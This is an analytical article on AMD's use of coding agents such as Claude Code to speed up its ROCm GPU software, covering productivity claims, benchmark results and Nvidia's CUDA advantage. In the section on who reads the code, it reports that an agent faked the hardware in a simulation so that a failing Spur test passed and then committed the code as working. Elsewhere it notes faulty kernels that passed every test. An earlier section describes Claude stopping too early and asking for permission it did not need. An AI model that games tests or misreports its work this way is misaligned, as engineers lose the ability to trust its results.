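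His agents also wrote Spur, a replacement for Slurm, the decades-old program that many computing centres use to assign machines to jobs. AMD already runs Spur on several of its clusters. The rewrite took a single night according to the podcast's notes, but about a week according to Elangovan in *All software is an optimization of tokens and time*. Both could be true if the first version took a night and a usable one took a week. Either is very fast for software that AMD relies on, although the agents had Slurm's finished design to learn from.

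All of this happened before the July agreement. Elangovan returned to the podcast on 9 September. In *Tuning GPU Performance with AI Agents*, Bronsdon (2026) says the conversation was about agents that profile GPU workloads and tune kernels with Hyperloom and ROCm 10.

### Claude has company

In April, Elangovan named two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. AMD has also used OpenAI's models to design chips, according to *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026). PPA stands for power, performance and area, which chip designers have to trade off against each other. The work reportedly fitted a year of chip development into less than five months, and OpenAI's models also helped with AMD's new CPUs.

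Ferreira's article appeared in November, four months after AMD promised to adopt Claude "broadly", so AMD evidently didn't mean it would use only Claude. AMD also works with Synopsys, which makes software for designing chips. Silicon Semiconductor's *Synopsys advances agentic AI chip design with AMD and Microsoft* (2026) describes a Synopsys agent that looks for the root causes of chip verification failures. If AMD's engineers become much more productive, Claude will be only one of the reasons.

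### Ten times as productive at what?

Papermaster gives no baseline, deadline or unit of measurement for the tenfold goal. Zigler reports in *AMD is using agentic AI to rewrite ROCm and accelerate software delivery* that Elangovan's team similarly aims to move typical engineers from one or two times normal output to ten times or more. Zigler doesn't define output either.

Amdahl's law applies to an engineer's week as well as to a program. Suppose an engineer spends 40 percent of the week writing and testing code, and the rest on design, meetings and waiting for other people. Even if agents cut the time spent on code to zero, the engineer would be only 1.67 times as productive. For a tenfold gain, agents have to speed up more than 90 percent of the work. If they speed up 95 percent of it, they have to make that part 19 times as fast.

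The chip-design example is less impressive by this standard. If "weeks" means 15 working days, the agent was 15 times as fast on that problem. But if such problems take up a tenth of an engineer's time, solving all of them 15 times as fast would raise overall productivity by only about 10 percent.

Papermaster seems to understand this, because he expects little from adding agents to existing processes, which he compares to buying computers but keeping paper-based procedures. In July, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, told him in a discussion for AMD's *‘Advanced Insights’: Agentic AI and the Future of Software Development* that Anthropic looks for each new bottleneck and applies Claude to it, including in code review, security review and outage response. AMD would have to do something similar in most of its work to get near ten.

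#### What could AMD count?

Lines of code are the easiest measure of output to count and the least useful. Elangovan's 250,000 lines a week are far more than ten times what a person can type, but a good engineer sometimes improves a program by deleting code. Pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase, are a little better. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter on software development, reports that the heaviest AI users at Uber make 52 percent more pull requests than engineers who use AI less. Uber didn't report the quality of the changes, and its heaviest AI users may already have been its most productive engineers.

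A controlled experiment avoids that last problem by assigning AI use at random. The best-known one is by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well. They took 19 percent longer on the tasks where they were allowed to use AI. Afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, which is a good reason to distrust engineers' own estimates, including Elangovan's.

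Those developers had AI tools from early 2025. In METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, developers who returned from the first study took about 18 percent less time with AI (1.2 times as fast), and new participants took about 4 percent less. Both results were too imprecise to rule out no effect. METR believed the real gain was larger, because many developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

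Even the second experiment mostly predates the agents that changed Elangovan's mind. He said his Windows driver would not have been possible in December 2025. The experiments therefore can't rule out a tenfold speedup with the models of late 2026. But they tested people maintaining large, mature codebases, which is much closer to most work on ROCm than writing a new program from scratch, and the gains they found were far below tenfold. The chip-design work with OpenAI's models came closer, with a speedup of at least 2.4 times (twelve months of work in under five), although this is a company's estimate without a control group.

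AMD could run its own experiment by taking 200 similar ROCm bugs, having engineers fix a random half with agents and the rest without, and counting the hours of human work spent on each fix that still holds three months later. The three-month wait would stop a quick fix that breaks something else from counting as a success. AMD would need to do this soon, because once everyone relies on agents, few engineers will agree to work without them.

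### An AMD director's complaint about Claude Code

In early April 2026, less than four months before the agreement, an AMD director publicly complained on the code-hosting site GitHub that Claude Code had become much worse. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* connects the account that posted the complaint to Stella Laurenzo of AMD's AI group. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes the complaint's claim that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering".

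Laurenzo supported this with logs of 6,852 sessions, in which Claude had used tools such as file readers and compilers 234,760 times. Claw Times, citing The Register, gives two of the main findings. The average number of times Claude read code before making an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. AMD's team also had a script that caught Claude when it stopped too early, asked for unnecessary permission or avoided responsibility for a problem. The script caught nothing before 8 March, then about 10 cases a day until the end of the month.

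The second figure could have risen because the team used Claude more, but heavier use wouldn't explain why Claude read less before each edit. The state of the code might explain that. In the Hacker News discussion *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, one commenter suggested that dozens of agents had made the team's codebase so messy that Claude could no longer work in it properly. This is an outsider's guess, though AMD's figures can't rule it out. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the report, by analyzing its own logs.

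According to the report, Claude's thinking had become about 67 percent shorter by late February. Cherny replied within days that Claude Code had begun hiding the thinking from users and from saved logs, so the analysis had probably counted hidden thinking as missing. He did confirm two changes. Since 9 February, Opus 4.6 had set the length of its own thinking, and in early March Anthropic had lowered the default effort from high to medium. Users could reverse both changes, but the report's author wrote in the same discussion that the problem persisted at maximum effort and with the February change turned off.

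Many other users were complaining too. Fortune (2026) linked the decline to the lower effort setting, which uses fewer tokens, and some users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power. Anthropic denied to Axios that this was the reason. Later in April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* acknowledged that three changes had made the product worse:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
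|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort, to shorten long waits | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April |

The bug affected sessions that a user had left idle for more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when the user came back, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later step. Claude therefore continued working without a record of why it had made its earlier changes. An engineer who leaves agents running between meetings could easily run into this.

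Laurenzo was right that something was wrong, but Anthropic's explanation only partly fits AMD's data and leaves some of what AMD's team saw in March unexplained. The timing of the lower effort setting fits well, since it came four days before the script began to catch Claude, but the setting shouldn't have affected anyone already using maximum effort. The bug appeared only in the last week of March, and the third change came after the complaint.

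The episode shows a risk AMD takes by relying on a supplier's agent. Its engineers' tools got worse even though AMD had changed nothing, and it took weeks to find out why. Anthropic says the changes didn't affect its API, which other companies' programs use to access Claude directly. AMD could protect itself by rerunning a fixed set of its own tasks whenever Anthropic updates Claude Code, and by keeping a second agent available, such as Codex, which it already uses.

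### Twelve agents, 192 GPUs

An agent that writes GPU code has to run it on a GPU, and AMD's engineers apparently don't have enough GPUs. Shan and colleagues report that the engineers' chief complaint is the lack of stable GPU clusters for development and automated testing. They call this one of the two major risks facing AMD, along with production problems in the Helios racks.

According to Shan and colleagues, engineers have enough GPUs for work on a single server but not for distributed inference, where one model runs across several servers. An engineer working on distributed inference used to need a couple of servers, but with agents may now have dozens of experiments to run at once.

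An engineer running 12 agents, the upper end of Elangovan's range, would need 12 × 2 × 8 = 192 GPUs if each agent had two eight-GPU nodes to itself. AMD was adding 2,000 MI355Xs in July, enough for about ten such engineers. It planned to add another 6,000 MI325Xs and MI355Xs later in the year.

Both assumptions are rough, and the result depends heavily on the second.

| What each of the 12 agents needs | GPUs per engineer | Engineers served by 2,000 GPUs | By 8,000 GPUs |
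|---|---|---|---|
| Two nodes, all the time | 192 | 10 | 41 |
| One node, all the time | 96 | 20 | 83 |
| Two nodes, a quarter of the time | 48 | 41 | 166 |
| One GPU, all the time | 12 | 166 | 666 |

The third row is probably the most realistic for distributed inference, because agents also spend time reading, writing and compiling code. But it assumes perfect sharing, and agents would sometimes all need GPUs at the same time and have to wait. The bottom row covers tuning a single kernel, and AMD's new GPUs would support a lot of this work.

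AMD's engineers also lose time moving their work between cloud providers, because AMD relies heavily on temporary clusters. Its vLLM team had hoped that by the July product event, the number of tests that block faulty changes on AMD GPUs would be at least 90 percent of the number on Nvidia's. Shan and colleagues say that AMD's management then moved some of the team's clusters elsewhere, and progress reversed sharply. Nightly tests of vLLM and SGLang on the MI455X also missed their July target and are now due in October. Testing changes on the MI455X as well as the MI355X takes even more GPUs.

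This account is probably right about the shortage, because it is specific about which teams and deadlines suffered and praises AMD's software in other respects. However, it comes mainly from unnamed AMD engineers, and SemiAnalysis has urged AMD to buy more test GPUs since 2024. Shan and colleagues expect AMD to have less than a tenth of the stable capacity that Nvidia's developers have, even after the planned additions.

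AMD's main response on capacity is those 8,000 additional GPUs. Its executives describe the limits on agents differently. Starr wrote in April that the bottleneck is now often whether people know how to reorganize their work, rather than computing power. He was writing mostly about chip design, though, where engineers test a simulated chip and don't need racks of finished GPUs. Papermaster, writing less than three weeks after the SemiAnalysis article, argued that agents need more CPUs as well as GPUs, because they create about four times as much CPU work as an ordinary AI query. He did not address the shortage of test clusters.

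Simulation could relieve some of the pressure. Shan and colleagues recommend it for distributed inference, and Elangovan has had agents write a simulator of AMD's GPUs. A simulator can check whether a program gives the right answer, but it can't replace a real GPU in the final test. For example, when a test of Spur failed, one of Elangovan's agents simulated the hardware in a way that made the test pass, then committed the code as working. Elangovan said the real hardware "doesn't work like that".

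### Who reads the code?

Elangovan responds to such tricks by requiring more tests. He used to advise programmers to spend 80 percent of their time on tests, and now advises 99 percent or more. He made an agent write 100 tests before it started on one GPU memory feature. Some were redundant, but he judged that code that passed them all would be good. He lets his agents run commands without asking permission, and one of them fixes reported bugs in Spur and ships the fixes if the tests pass.

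Elangovan has little choice but to work this way at such volumes. A careful reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would need 625 hours, or almost 16 working weeks, to read 250,000 lines. When Elangovan spent ten minutes explaining six of his projects to a colleague who also works with agents, the colleague couldn't follow. The colleague's agent then read the code and plans and wrote a summary that Elangovan found accurate. But two agents can miss the same mistake, especially if they run on the same model.

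Anthropic's bug got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the company's own daily use of the product. When Anthropic later asked its models to review the faulty change, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. Better models will make agents more useful as reviewers, but in April 2026 even Anthropic couldn't rely on tests and reviews alone.

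Elangovan described these habits as his personal way of working, and said AMD still reviews and tests what outsiders contribute to ROCm. Chip designers have to be stricter, because AMD can replace a faulty driver with a download but can't change the circuits in a chip that a customer has already installed. Starr therefore wants agents to work within AMD's existing validation process, with people overseeing them. That makes human review a larger part of the work in chip design and makes a tenfold gain harder to reach.

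Agents also lack much of what experienced engineers know. Papermaster concedes that some processes don't suit agents yet, particularly where data is fragmented or nobody has clearly documented how the work is done. An engineer may know, for example, that a certain test fails at random on one cluster. An agent without that knowledge could spend a night rewriting correct code to make the test pass. This is less of a problem for ROCm than for AMD's confidential chip designs, because models like Claude have learned about ROCm's public code in training.

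AMD is trying to capture its specialists' knowledge in workflows that agents can reuse, but the specialists, whose time AMD most wants to save, must first write much of it down. Adoption is also uneven. Elangovan sees a split between engineers who already direct many agents and others who are only starting to learn, and he runs an "AI anonymous" group where people can ask basic questions without embarrassment. He also taught a colleague from human resources to use Claude Code, and the colleague then began fixing software bugs.

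## Has AMD's software improved since the agreement, and is Claude the reason?

AMD's GPU software has become faster since 22 July 2026, but it was already improving quickly in the months before. Claude probably helped in both periods, but public measurements show only how fast the software is, not what made it faster.

The most useful measurements come from InferenceX, because SemiAnalysis reruns its tests as the software changes. Each test measures two speeds. Throughput is the number of tokens a GPU handles per second across all users, and it largely determines what it costs to serve a model. Interactivity is the number of tokens per second that one user receives. An operator can usually raise one by lowering the other, because a GPU that handles more requests at once answers each one more slowly.

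### Large gains before July

In March 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 became about 12 times faster for each user on AMD's MI355X. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* reports that, with eight GPUs handling four requests at a time, each user received 6.6 tokens a second on 1 March and 78.9 on 26 March. At equal throughput, the gain in speed per user was up to 15-fold. Shan and colleagues later wrote of an 18-fold gain, which is more than these figures support.

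Much of the gain came from getting vLLM to use a kernel AMD already had. Attention consists of many parallel calculations, called heads, which the serving engine divides among the GPUs. AITER's fast attention kernel accepted only 16 or 128 heads per GPU. With Kimi K2.5 spread over eight GPUs, each GPU had eight heads, so vLLM fell back on a slower general-purpose kernel. The fix repeats the eight heads to make 16. The fast kernel does twice the necessary work as a result, but it is still much faster than the general-purpose one. SemiAnalysis attributes most of the gain to this change, but AMD's tuning of its 4-bit matrix kernels and a new test configuration also contributed.

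The 7.7-fold gain is so large mostly because AMD's starting point was poor. Peak throughput rose from 349 to 2,687 tokens a second per GPU, while the B200, the Nvidia GPU that testers usually compare with the MI355X, reached 4,021. AMD therefore went from 9 percent of the B200's throughput to 67 percent. Closing the rest of the gap would take a gain of only 1.5 times, but that could well be harder, since AMD may not have another fast kernel that it isn't already using.

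Two other models show the same pattern. All the figures are for prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000.

| Model | Period | Peak tokens per second per GPU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 to 26 March | 349 to 2,687 | 7.7× |
| Qwen3.5 | February to May | 1,300 to 6,400 | 4.9× |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 days | 20 to 2,256 | 110× |

SemiAnalysis attributes the DeepSeek result to 31 performance changes. Before the changes, the model barely ran, at 20 tokens a second, and even afterwards each user received only 9.4 tokens a second at peak throughput. SemiAnalysis's headline figure for Qwen3.5, "up to 19x", is nearly four times the gain in peak throughput.

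SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* traces the Qwen3.5 gains to particular code changes. One replaced the kernel that chooses which of the model's sub-networks, or experts, process each token. The new kernel was 1.3 to 6.3 times as fast, but the server's total throughput rose by only 1.9 percent in a test with shorter prompts.

By early summer, AMD was competitive on some models from their release. MiniMax M3 came out in June, and AMD reports that by 26 June the MI355X handled 3,600 to 8,500 tokens a second, depending on interactivity, compared with 2,500 to 7,700 for Nvidia's B200. But the AMD GPUs ran a 4-bit version of the model, while the Nvidia GPUs ran an 8-bit version, which moves about twice as much data per weight. The comparison also used AMD's own engine, ATOM, rather than vLLM, which most customers would use. AMD itself calls the contest close and says which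 GPU is faster depends on number format and workload.

A test outside InferenceX also found the two GPUs fairly close. In Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (July 2026), the MI355X had 1.3 times the B200's throughput on GPT-OSS-120B and 1.27 times on Qwen3-Next-80B, while the B200 was 17 percent ahead on Kimi K2.6. The MI355X produced 1.4 to 2.2 times as many tokens per dollar, mostly because of its lower price. For each model, the gain per dollar divided by the gain in speed is about 1.66, so the test must have counted the B200 as about 66 percent more expensive.

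### The agentic test of August 2026

On 24 August, a month after the agreement, SemiAnalysis published results from AgentX, its test based on recorded coding-agent sessions. Every request in such a session contains the whole conversation so far, so the server has already processed most of each prompt. A good server keeps the earlier results in its KV cache and computes only what is new.

SemiAnalysis replaced the text of the sessions to protect its staff's privacy. Its *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* explains that the published recordings keep the length and timing of each request, the branches where an agent starts sub-agents, and the pattern of repeated text. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) describe cutting each prompt into blocks of 64 tokens and giving each block a code that depends on the blocks before it. Two prompts that begin with the same text therefore begin with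 the same codes, so the replay can fill the blocks with made-up text without losing the repetition.

AMD's results varied widely from model to model:

| Model | Result in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | Nvidia far ahead |
| Qwen3.5 | Nvidia over 20 times better at 90 tokens a second per user, both on SGLang |
| GLM 5.3 | Nvidia up to 5 times cheaper at 150 tokens a second per user, on SGLang; AMD's ATOM cheaper than an Nvidia GB300 rack in part of the range |
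| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Close on cost |
| Kimi K3 | ATOM cheaper than a GB300 rack in part of the range |

AMD claimed a lead on MiniMax M3 in June, but Quilici and colleagues later called its software performance on that model "horrible", especially with long prompts. They blamed AMD's engineering managers for rewarding work on short, single requests and ignoring long sessions. SemiAnalysis had begun to measure long sessions, which AMD had neglected, so the verdict doesn't mean that ROCm got worse after July.

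ATOM's handling of DeepSeek V4 shows how bad the neglect was. ATOM found most of the reusable text in its cache but discarded the match because a small piece of related data was missing, so only 5.6 percent of the prompt text came from the cache. A fix raised the share to 96.45 percent. For a typical prompt of 140,000 tokens, that would cut the number of tokens to process again from about 132,000 to about 5,000, a reduction by a factor of more than 25 without making any kernel faster.

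When the GPU's memory is full, a server can move part of the cache to the computer's main memory and fetch it back later. Until version 7.14, ROCm itself also lacked a function for copying many pieces of data in one batch, so vLLM had to copy them one after another. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* lists this among the reasons for the model's results. None of AMD's best configurations for MiniMax M3 used main memory in this way, while all of Nvidia's did when more than 20 sessions ran at once.

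Nvidia's software kept improving too. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that AMD matched Nvidia's B200 on performance per dollar until 21 August, when new vLLM code put the B200 ahead. Inferact, whose engineers help maintain vLLM, wrote the code with Nvidia. Anyone who judges the collaboration by AMD's position relative to Nvidia would count this as a setback, even though AMD's GPUs were no slower than before.

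### September and after

In September, SemiAnalysis reported that AMD had achieved an 11-fold gain on MiniMax M3 in under 19 days. A gain that large so soon after the August results probably came largely from repairing faults like ATOM's discarded cache matches. The gain also doesn't show that AMD caught up with Nvidia. If the gap had been as wide as it was for Qwen3.5, Nvidia would still have been almost twice as fast afterward.

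In September, vLLM reported that the same model's output on four MI355Xs had risen to 3.1 times its launch level with 32 short requests at a time, and to 2.1 times with 128. On AgentX, with 28 sessions at once, the server found 92.1 percent of the prompt text in its cache, compared with 96.7 percent for a perfect cache. The median wait for the first token was 0.65 seconds. These are good results for a coding agent's user, but vLLM doesn't compare them with Nvidia's.

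It is hard to tell how much of the progress on newly launched models came before the agreement and how much came after, because the work began in June and continued into the summer, and vLLM gives only the totals. A fair comparison would also have to account for a model's age. AMD's speed on a new model tends to start low and climb steeply for a few weeks, so almost any period that includes a launch will show large gains, with or without a new partner.

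AMD has also shown that it can run the MI355X at a larger scale. Schilling reports in *MLPerf Inference v6.1* that AMD used 512 of the GPUs in the September round of MLPerf, an industry contest. The same round included the first results for Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, which is the real competitor for the MI455X.

### Tests that block bad code

Speed records can come from a few weeks of intense work on one model. The number of tests that check AMD's code changes more slowly and matters more to a customer who has to run the software for years.

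The vLLM project can run a test on AMD GPUs just for information, or it can make the test a gate, which blocks any change that fails it. SemiAnalysis therefore cares less about how many tests pass than about how many gates AMD has compared with Nvidia. Suppose Nvidia has 100 gates and AMD has 60, of which 57 pass. AMD can advertise a 95 percent pass rate, but a change that breaks one of the 40 functions gated only on Nvidia can go into vLLM without anyone noticing that it fails on AMD GPUs.

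AMD made progress in June 2026, when vLLM added AMD gates for eight major groups of tests, including attention and the accuracy of small models. AMD then missed its July target for gates because of a shortage of test GPUs. SGLang did better, and in June it began nightly tests of DeepSeek V4 on two connected MI355X servers, one for prefill and one for decode.

The weakest area in July was Kubernetes, the software that most large operators use to run programs across many servers. AMD is a founding partner of llm-d, a project for serving language models with Kubernetes. Yet llm-d ran nightly tests for Nvidia's network card and none for AMD's. This was another July target that AMD missed. Claude could write such tests quickly, but somebody still has to provide the machines to run them.

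### Optimizations that fail together

Serving a large model may require several optimizations at once, such as using 4-bit numbers, putting prefill and decode on separate servers, and spreading the model's experts over dozens of GPUs. In February 2026, *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reported that each of these worked alone in AMD's software but combinations of them often broke.

Shan and colleagues conclude that AMD can't yet assume a combination of serving techniques will work on a new model. Before March, DeepSeek-R1 gave correct answers on AMD GPUs when prefill and decode ran on separate servers. When engineers also had each GPU handle the attention for its own share of the requests, the model's score on a maths test fell from over 95 percent to nearly zero. AMD has fixed that fault. By July, several combinations worked for DeepSeek V4, but one for Kimi still crashed with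 a memory fault and another ran only with an important speed feature turned off.

Some combinations also brought little benefit. Quilici and colleagues found in August that using separate eight-GPU servers for prefill and decode made DeepSeek V4 only slightly faster under heavy load and slower when users wanted quick responses. The vLLM project reports better results with MiniMax M3. The median wait for the first token was 223 seconds in an early version and 1.3 seconds after the developers rebalanced the servers. Each GPU also handled three times as many tokens, although the later test had half as many simultaneous requests.

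These failures matter for the collaboration because Anthropic serves large models on many connected GPUs. In March, the MI355X's best throughput on Kimi K2.5 was two thirds that of a single B200 server, but about a fifth that of Nvidia's rack-scale systems. AMD's Helios racks are supposed to close that gap, but they can do so only if the software for spreading a model across them works.

### Is the MI455X ready?

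*AMD's Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026) describes major changes to the chip's processing units and a rack that connects 72 GPUs, up from eight in earlier AMD systems. AMD also needs new kernels for the chip's new instruction set, whereas Nvidia's Rubin GPUs use instructions very similar to those of the previous generation.

Shan and colleagues examined the public code in July, just after the agreement. AMD's kernel libraries had received well over a hundred proposed changes for the MI455X since spring, though developers had closed about a quarter without using them. PyTorch had basic support for the chip, but it required a version of ROCm that AMD had not yet released and came without tests on the chip. SGLang published its first nightly version for the MI455X on 22 July, the day of the announcement. That version also came without tests, and its copy of AMD's communication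 software was too old to spread a model's experts across many GPUs.

vLLM could run four models, partly on a simulator, with unstable results. In short, one server could run a model, but the public software could not yet use a whole Helios rack well.

Anthropic and other customers had their first racks running by early November, so at least some MI455X software must have worked by then. But they may be using private code, and a customer with its own kernel engineers can start long before the public versions of vLLM and SGLang are ready. The better measure is whether those public versions pass the same blocking tests on the MI455X as on Nvidia's GPUs.

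This is also the area where the agreement has the best chance of making a visible difference. AMD needs many new kernels and already has working MI355X versions of most of them, and Claude is good at adapting kernels to another chip. MoRI, the software that moves data between AMD's GPUs, depends on only five or six engineers, who also have to prepare it for Helios. If work on MoRI's public plan for late 2026 goes much faster than a team of that size could normally manage, the use of an AI agent would be a plausible explanation.

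### Who did the work?

The largest documented gains came before July, so the agreement can't have caused them. Claude may still have contributed, because some AMD engineers were using Claude Code months before the agreement and GEAK already ran on it. Comparing ROCm before and after 22 July can therefore show only whether the agreement helped, not whether Claude did.

Many people contributed to the gains. vLLM's account of MiniMax M3 thanks 26 contributors by name, from AMD, SemiAnalysis and elsewhere, and never mentions Claude. Shan and colleagues credit AMD's engineers in Shanghai with much of the company's best inference software. The AgentX benchmark also strongly influenced the work by showing engineers what to fix. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 changes to serving software guided by the benchmark, though some were for Nvidia's GPUs.

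The names on a change don't show whether its author used AI. One of the changes to MiniMax M3 made it possible to use a small draft model, which guesses several tokens ahead so that the large model can check them all at once. vLLM lists this change without mentioning AI, but Shan and colleagues include it, as number 45546, among the changes that SemiAnalysis's staff made with agents. The staff use both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and Shan and colleagues don't specify which one worked on this change. An agent therefore helped with at least one important improvement to AMD's public software, but it may not have been Claude.

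SemiAnalysis's engineers consider the agents essential to their pace and write that a team of two or three people could not have fixed and tested so many models three to six months earlier. In *Performance per dollar is getting faster and cheaper*, Ye (2026) makes a similar point for the startup Wafer, which tuned the GLM-5.2 model on the MI355X and reached 80 percent of a B200's performance. Ye says improving agents are closing the gap with Nvidia. Wafer has an interest in the claim because it sells this kind of tuning, but SemiAnalysis does not depend on AMD's success and reports the same experience.

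The clearest case of Claude writing AMD kernels is still Anthropic's three-day bring-up on the MI355X. InferenceX can't measure that work because it tests open models on software anyone can download. Even if the collaboration doubled Claude's speed on AMD's GPUs, its results would not change unless some of the code reached vLLM, SGLang or ROCm.

The evidence suggests that agents, including Claude, have sped up work on AMD's software by a meaningful but unknown amount since at least early 2026. There is little sign so far that the July agreement changed the pace. A change would be surprising, because SemiAnalysis published its August results only 33 days after the agreement, and the engineers' most urgent task is probably to prepare for Anthropic's first gigawatt in 2027.

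#### What co-author lines can show

When Claude Code saves a change to a project's history, it normally adds a line that names Claude as a co-author. Anyone could look for direct evidence of Claude's use by searching ROCm's public repositories for this line and counting how often it appears each month.

The count would establish that Claude took part in particular changes, but it would be a poor measure of how much Claude contributed. Developers can turn the line off, and it may disappear when a maintainer combines several saved changes into one. The line looks the same whether Claude wrote a whole kernel or corrected a comment. A rise after July could also mean that AMD had started telling staff to leave the line in.

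Some changes also matter more than others. If Claude had co-written 500 of 1,000 changes to vLLM's AMD code, but a person had written the one that let Kimi K2.5 use the fast kernel, most of that month's gain would have come from that person's change. Claude could just as easily have written that change and few of the others.

#### What would isolate Claude's part

For each change, AMD would need to record which model worked on it, how many hours people spent on it, and how much faster it made the whole server. AMD could then rebuild the software without Claude's changes and run the same benchmark on the same GPUs.

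Even this would not divide the credit neatly, because some changes work only together. Suppose a server produces 100 tokens a second. Claude's change and an engineer's each have no effect alone, but together they raise output to 200. Removing either one loses the entire gain, so each appears to deserve all the credit. One solution is to add the changes in every possible order and average the gain from each, which here gives each half the credit. ATOM's cache had a dependency of this kind, because developers had to repair two other faults before they could measure the fix that raised the share of reused text to 96 percent.

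Developers can also credit an improvement to the wrong change. vLLM's developers first believed that a 4-bit method for sending data between GPUs had helped MiniMax M3. They had turned the method on, but then found that it applied only to transfers of at least 16 megabytes, and theirs were about 1.5 megabytes. They withdrew the claim because they couldn't confirm from their logs that the method had ever run.

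Rebuilding the software also doesn't show what would have happened without Claude. An engineer might have written the same kernel a week later, in which case Claude only brought the gain a week sooner. To measure Claude's effect, AMD could randomly assign slow kernels to engineers with Claude, with Codex or with no agent, and give all three groups the same number of GPUs and days. Comparing the first two groups would show whether Claude in particular matters, and comparing them with the third would show how much agents help.

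AMD already has some of the necessary records in the Claude Code session logs that its director's April complaint was based on. Matching such logs to the changes AMD later merged would be a much better start than counting co-author lines.

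## Does AI-written software weaken Nvidia's advantage?

Investors and technology writers call CUDA Nvidia's "moat" because it protects the company even from chips as fast as its own. Some of them now expect AI to weaken that protection. They argue that companies stay with Nvidia largely because moving their software to another chip is slow and expensive. In their view, coding agents make the move cheap, so buyers will give more weight to the hardware's price and speed, and Nvidia will find it harder to keep its prices as high.

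The investment newsletter fundaai makes the most direct case that AI-written software could weaken Nvidia's advantage. It argues that moving a leading model off CUDA used to take a team months but may come to take weeks or even days with agents, which would leave Nvidia with a weaker hold on its customers than investors have assumed. Downing drew a similar conclusion from Anthropic's three-day bring-up. Based on their own work with agents, Shan and colleagues make the narrower claim that agents offset Nvidia's advantage in number of engineers.

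In *Jensen Huang*, an interview from April 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that five big cloud companies provide 60 percent of Nvidia's revenue and can afford to write their own kernels. He added that AI is getting especially good at work that a program can check, which includes writing kernels. He asked Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, whether the company could still keep its margins of more than 70 percent.

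At a 70 percent margin, a chip that costs $30 to make sells for $100. Huang replied that makers of custom AI chips keep about 65 percent, so they would sell a chip that costs the same to make for about $86. That chip would have to run at 86 percent of Nvidia's speed to match it per dollar, and weak software can easily slow a chip by more than the 14 percent difference. Huang's figure doesn't cover AMD's GPUs, but the same reasoning applies to them, so a lower price attracts buyers only once the software is nearly as good as Nvidia's.

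### Is software what keeps buyers with Nvidia?

Software is a large part of the reason many buyers choose Nvidia. 凤凰网科技's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026), which retells a Business Insider report, mentions internal Amazon documents that described CUDA as a main obstacle to getting customers to adopt Amazon's own AI chips. Companies have written millions of lines of code for CUDA and built their working methods around it.

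AMD now plays down the importance of CUDA. Andrew Dieckmann, who runs its data-centre GPU business, said in July that he hardly ever discusses CUDA with customers, according to 快科技's *NVIDIA最深的护城河要凉！AMD放言：CUDA已不值一提* (2026). Most of them program through serving frameworks and never use CUDA directly, and in 2026 AI agents also began to help them optimize for AMD. Marshall Choy of the Korean chip startup Rebellions goes further, saying in The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* that CUDA "is no longer a factor" in inference.

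Both men sell alternatives to Nvidia, and if they were entirely right, agents would have little left to do. But a framework lets customers ignore CUDA only when someone has made it fast on the other chip. When vLLM couldn't use AMD's best attention kernel for Kimi K2.5, customers got a fraction of the speed they had paid for, even though they had written no CUDA code. Much of the work of switching has passed from customers to AMD and the developers of serving engines, and agents can still reduce that work.

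Huang gave Patel two other reasons to choose Nvidia. When a program fails on CUDA, a developer can usually assume the mistake is in the new code rather than Nvidia's. And because every large cloud rents out Nvidia GPUs, a company that writes for them can run its software almost anywhere. Agents can't quickly give developers the same confidence in AMD's software. But they make the second reason less important, because a company that can easily move its programs to other GPUs doesn't need the same GPU everywhere.

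AMD's largest orders, from OpenAI and Meta, are poor evidence that switching from Nvidia has become cheaper, because AMD is giving both customers warrants for its own shares. Shan and colleagues calculate that the warrants could be worth about 105 percent of what the two companies spend on the racks, if AMD's share price reaches $600 and both buy the full amount. A customer that may get all its money back can tolerate a lot of software problems. Anthropic's order is better evidence because Anthropic gets no AMD stock, although AMD has promised to invest in Anthropic.

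### How much cheaper is the move with agents?

Jeremy Nixon, founder of the startup Infinity, told Business Insider that his team had used agents to rebuild CUDA-like software for the chip startup d-Matrix in about ten hours. The Next Web gives no speed or test results for that software, so it could be anything from a working demonstration to a serious alternative to CUDA.

Bing Xu, who founded the AI software startup INT21 and sold an earlier one to Nvidia, says agents produce code faster than people can verify it. The faulty kernels that passed every test in KernelBench support his point. Chris Lattner, head of the AI software company Modular, calls the excitement "very overblown". He says writing code is a small part of the job compared with tuning it for real use, and that agents have few public examples of chip software to learn from. Modular sells software that runs on many kinds of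 chip, and would lose business if agents could move code between chips for almost nothing.

Lattner's company, Modular, is also a useful comparison for Anthropic's three days. *Achieving State-of-the-Art Performance on AMD MI355* (Sharpe, Singh et al., 2025) describes how Modular moved its serving software to the MI355X in two weeks in September 2025. Two engineers did the work, and one was on holiday for part of it. Their matrix-multiplication kernel ran 3 percent faster than AMD's own library on one large test by the end of the first day. After two weeks, the software was up to 2.2 times as fast as AMD's version of vLLM.

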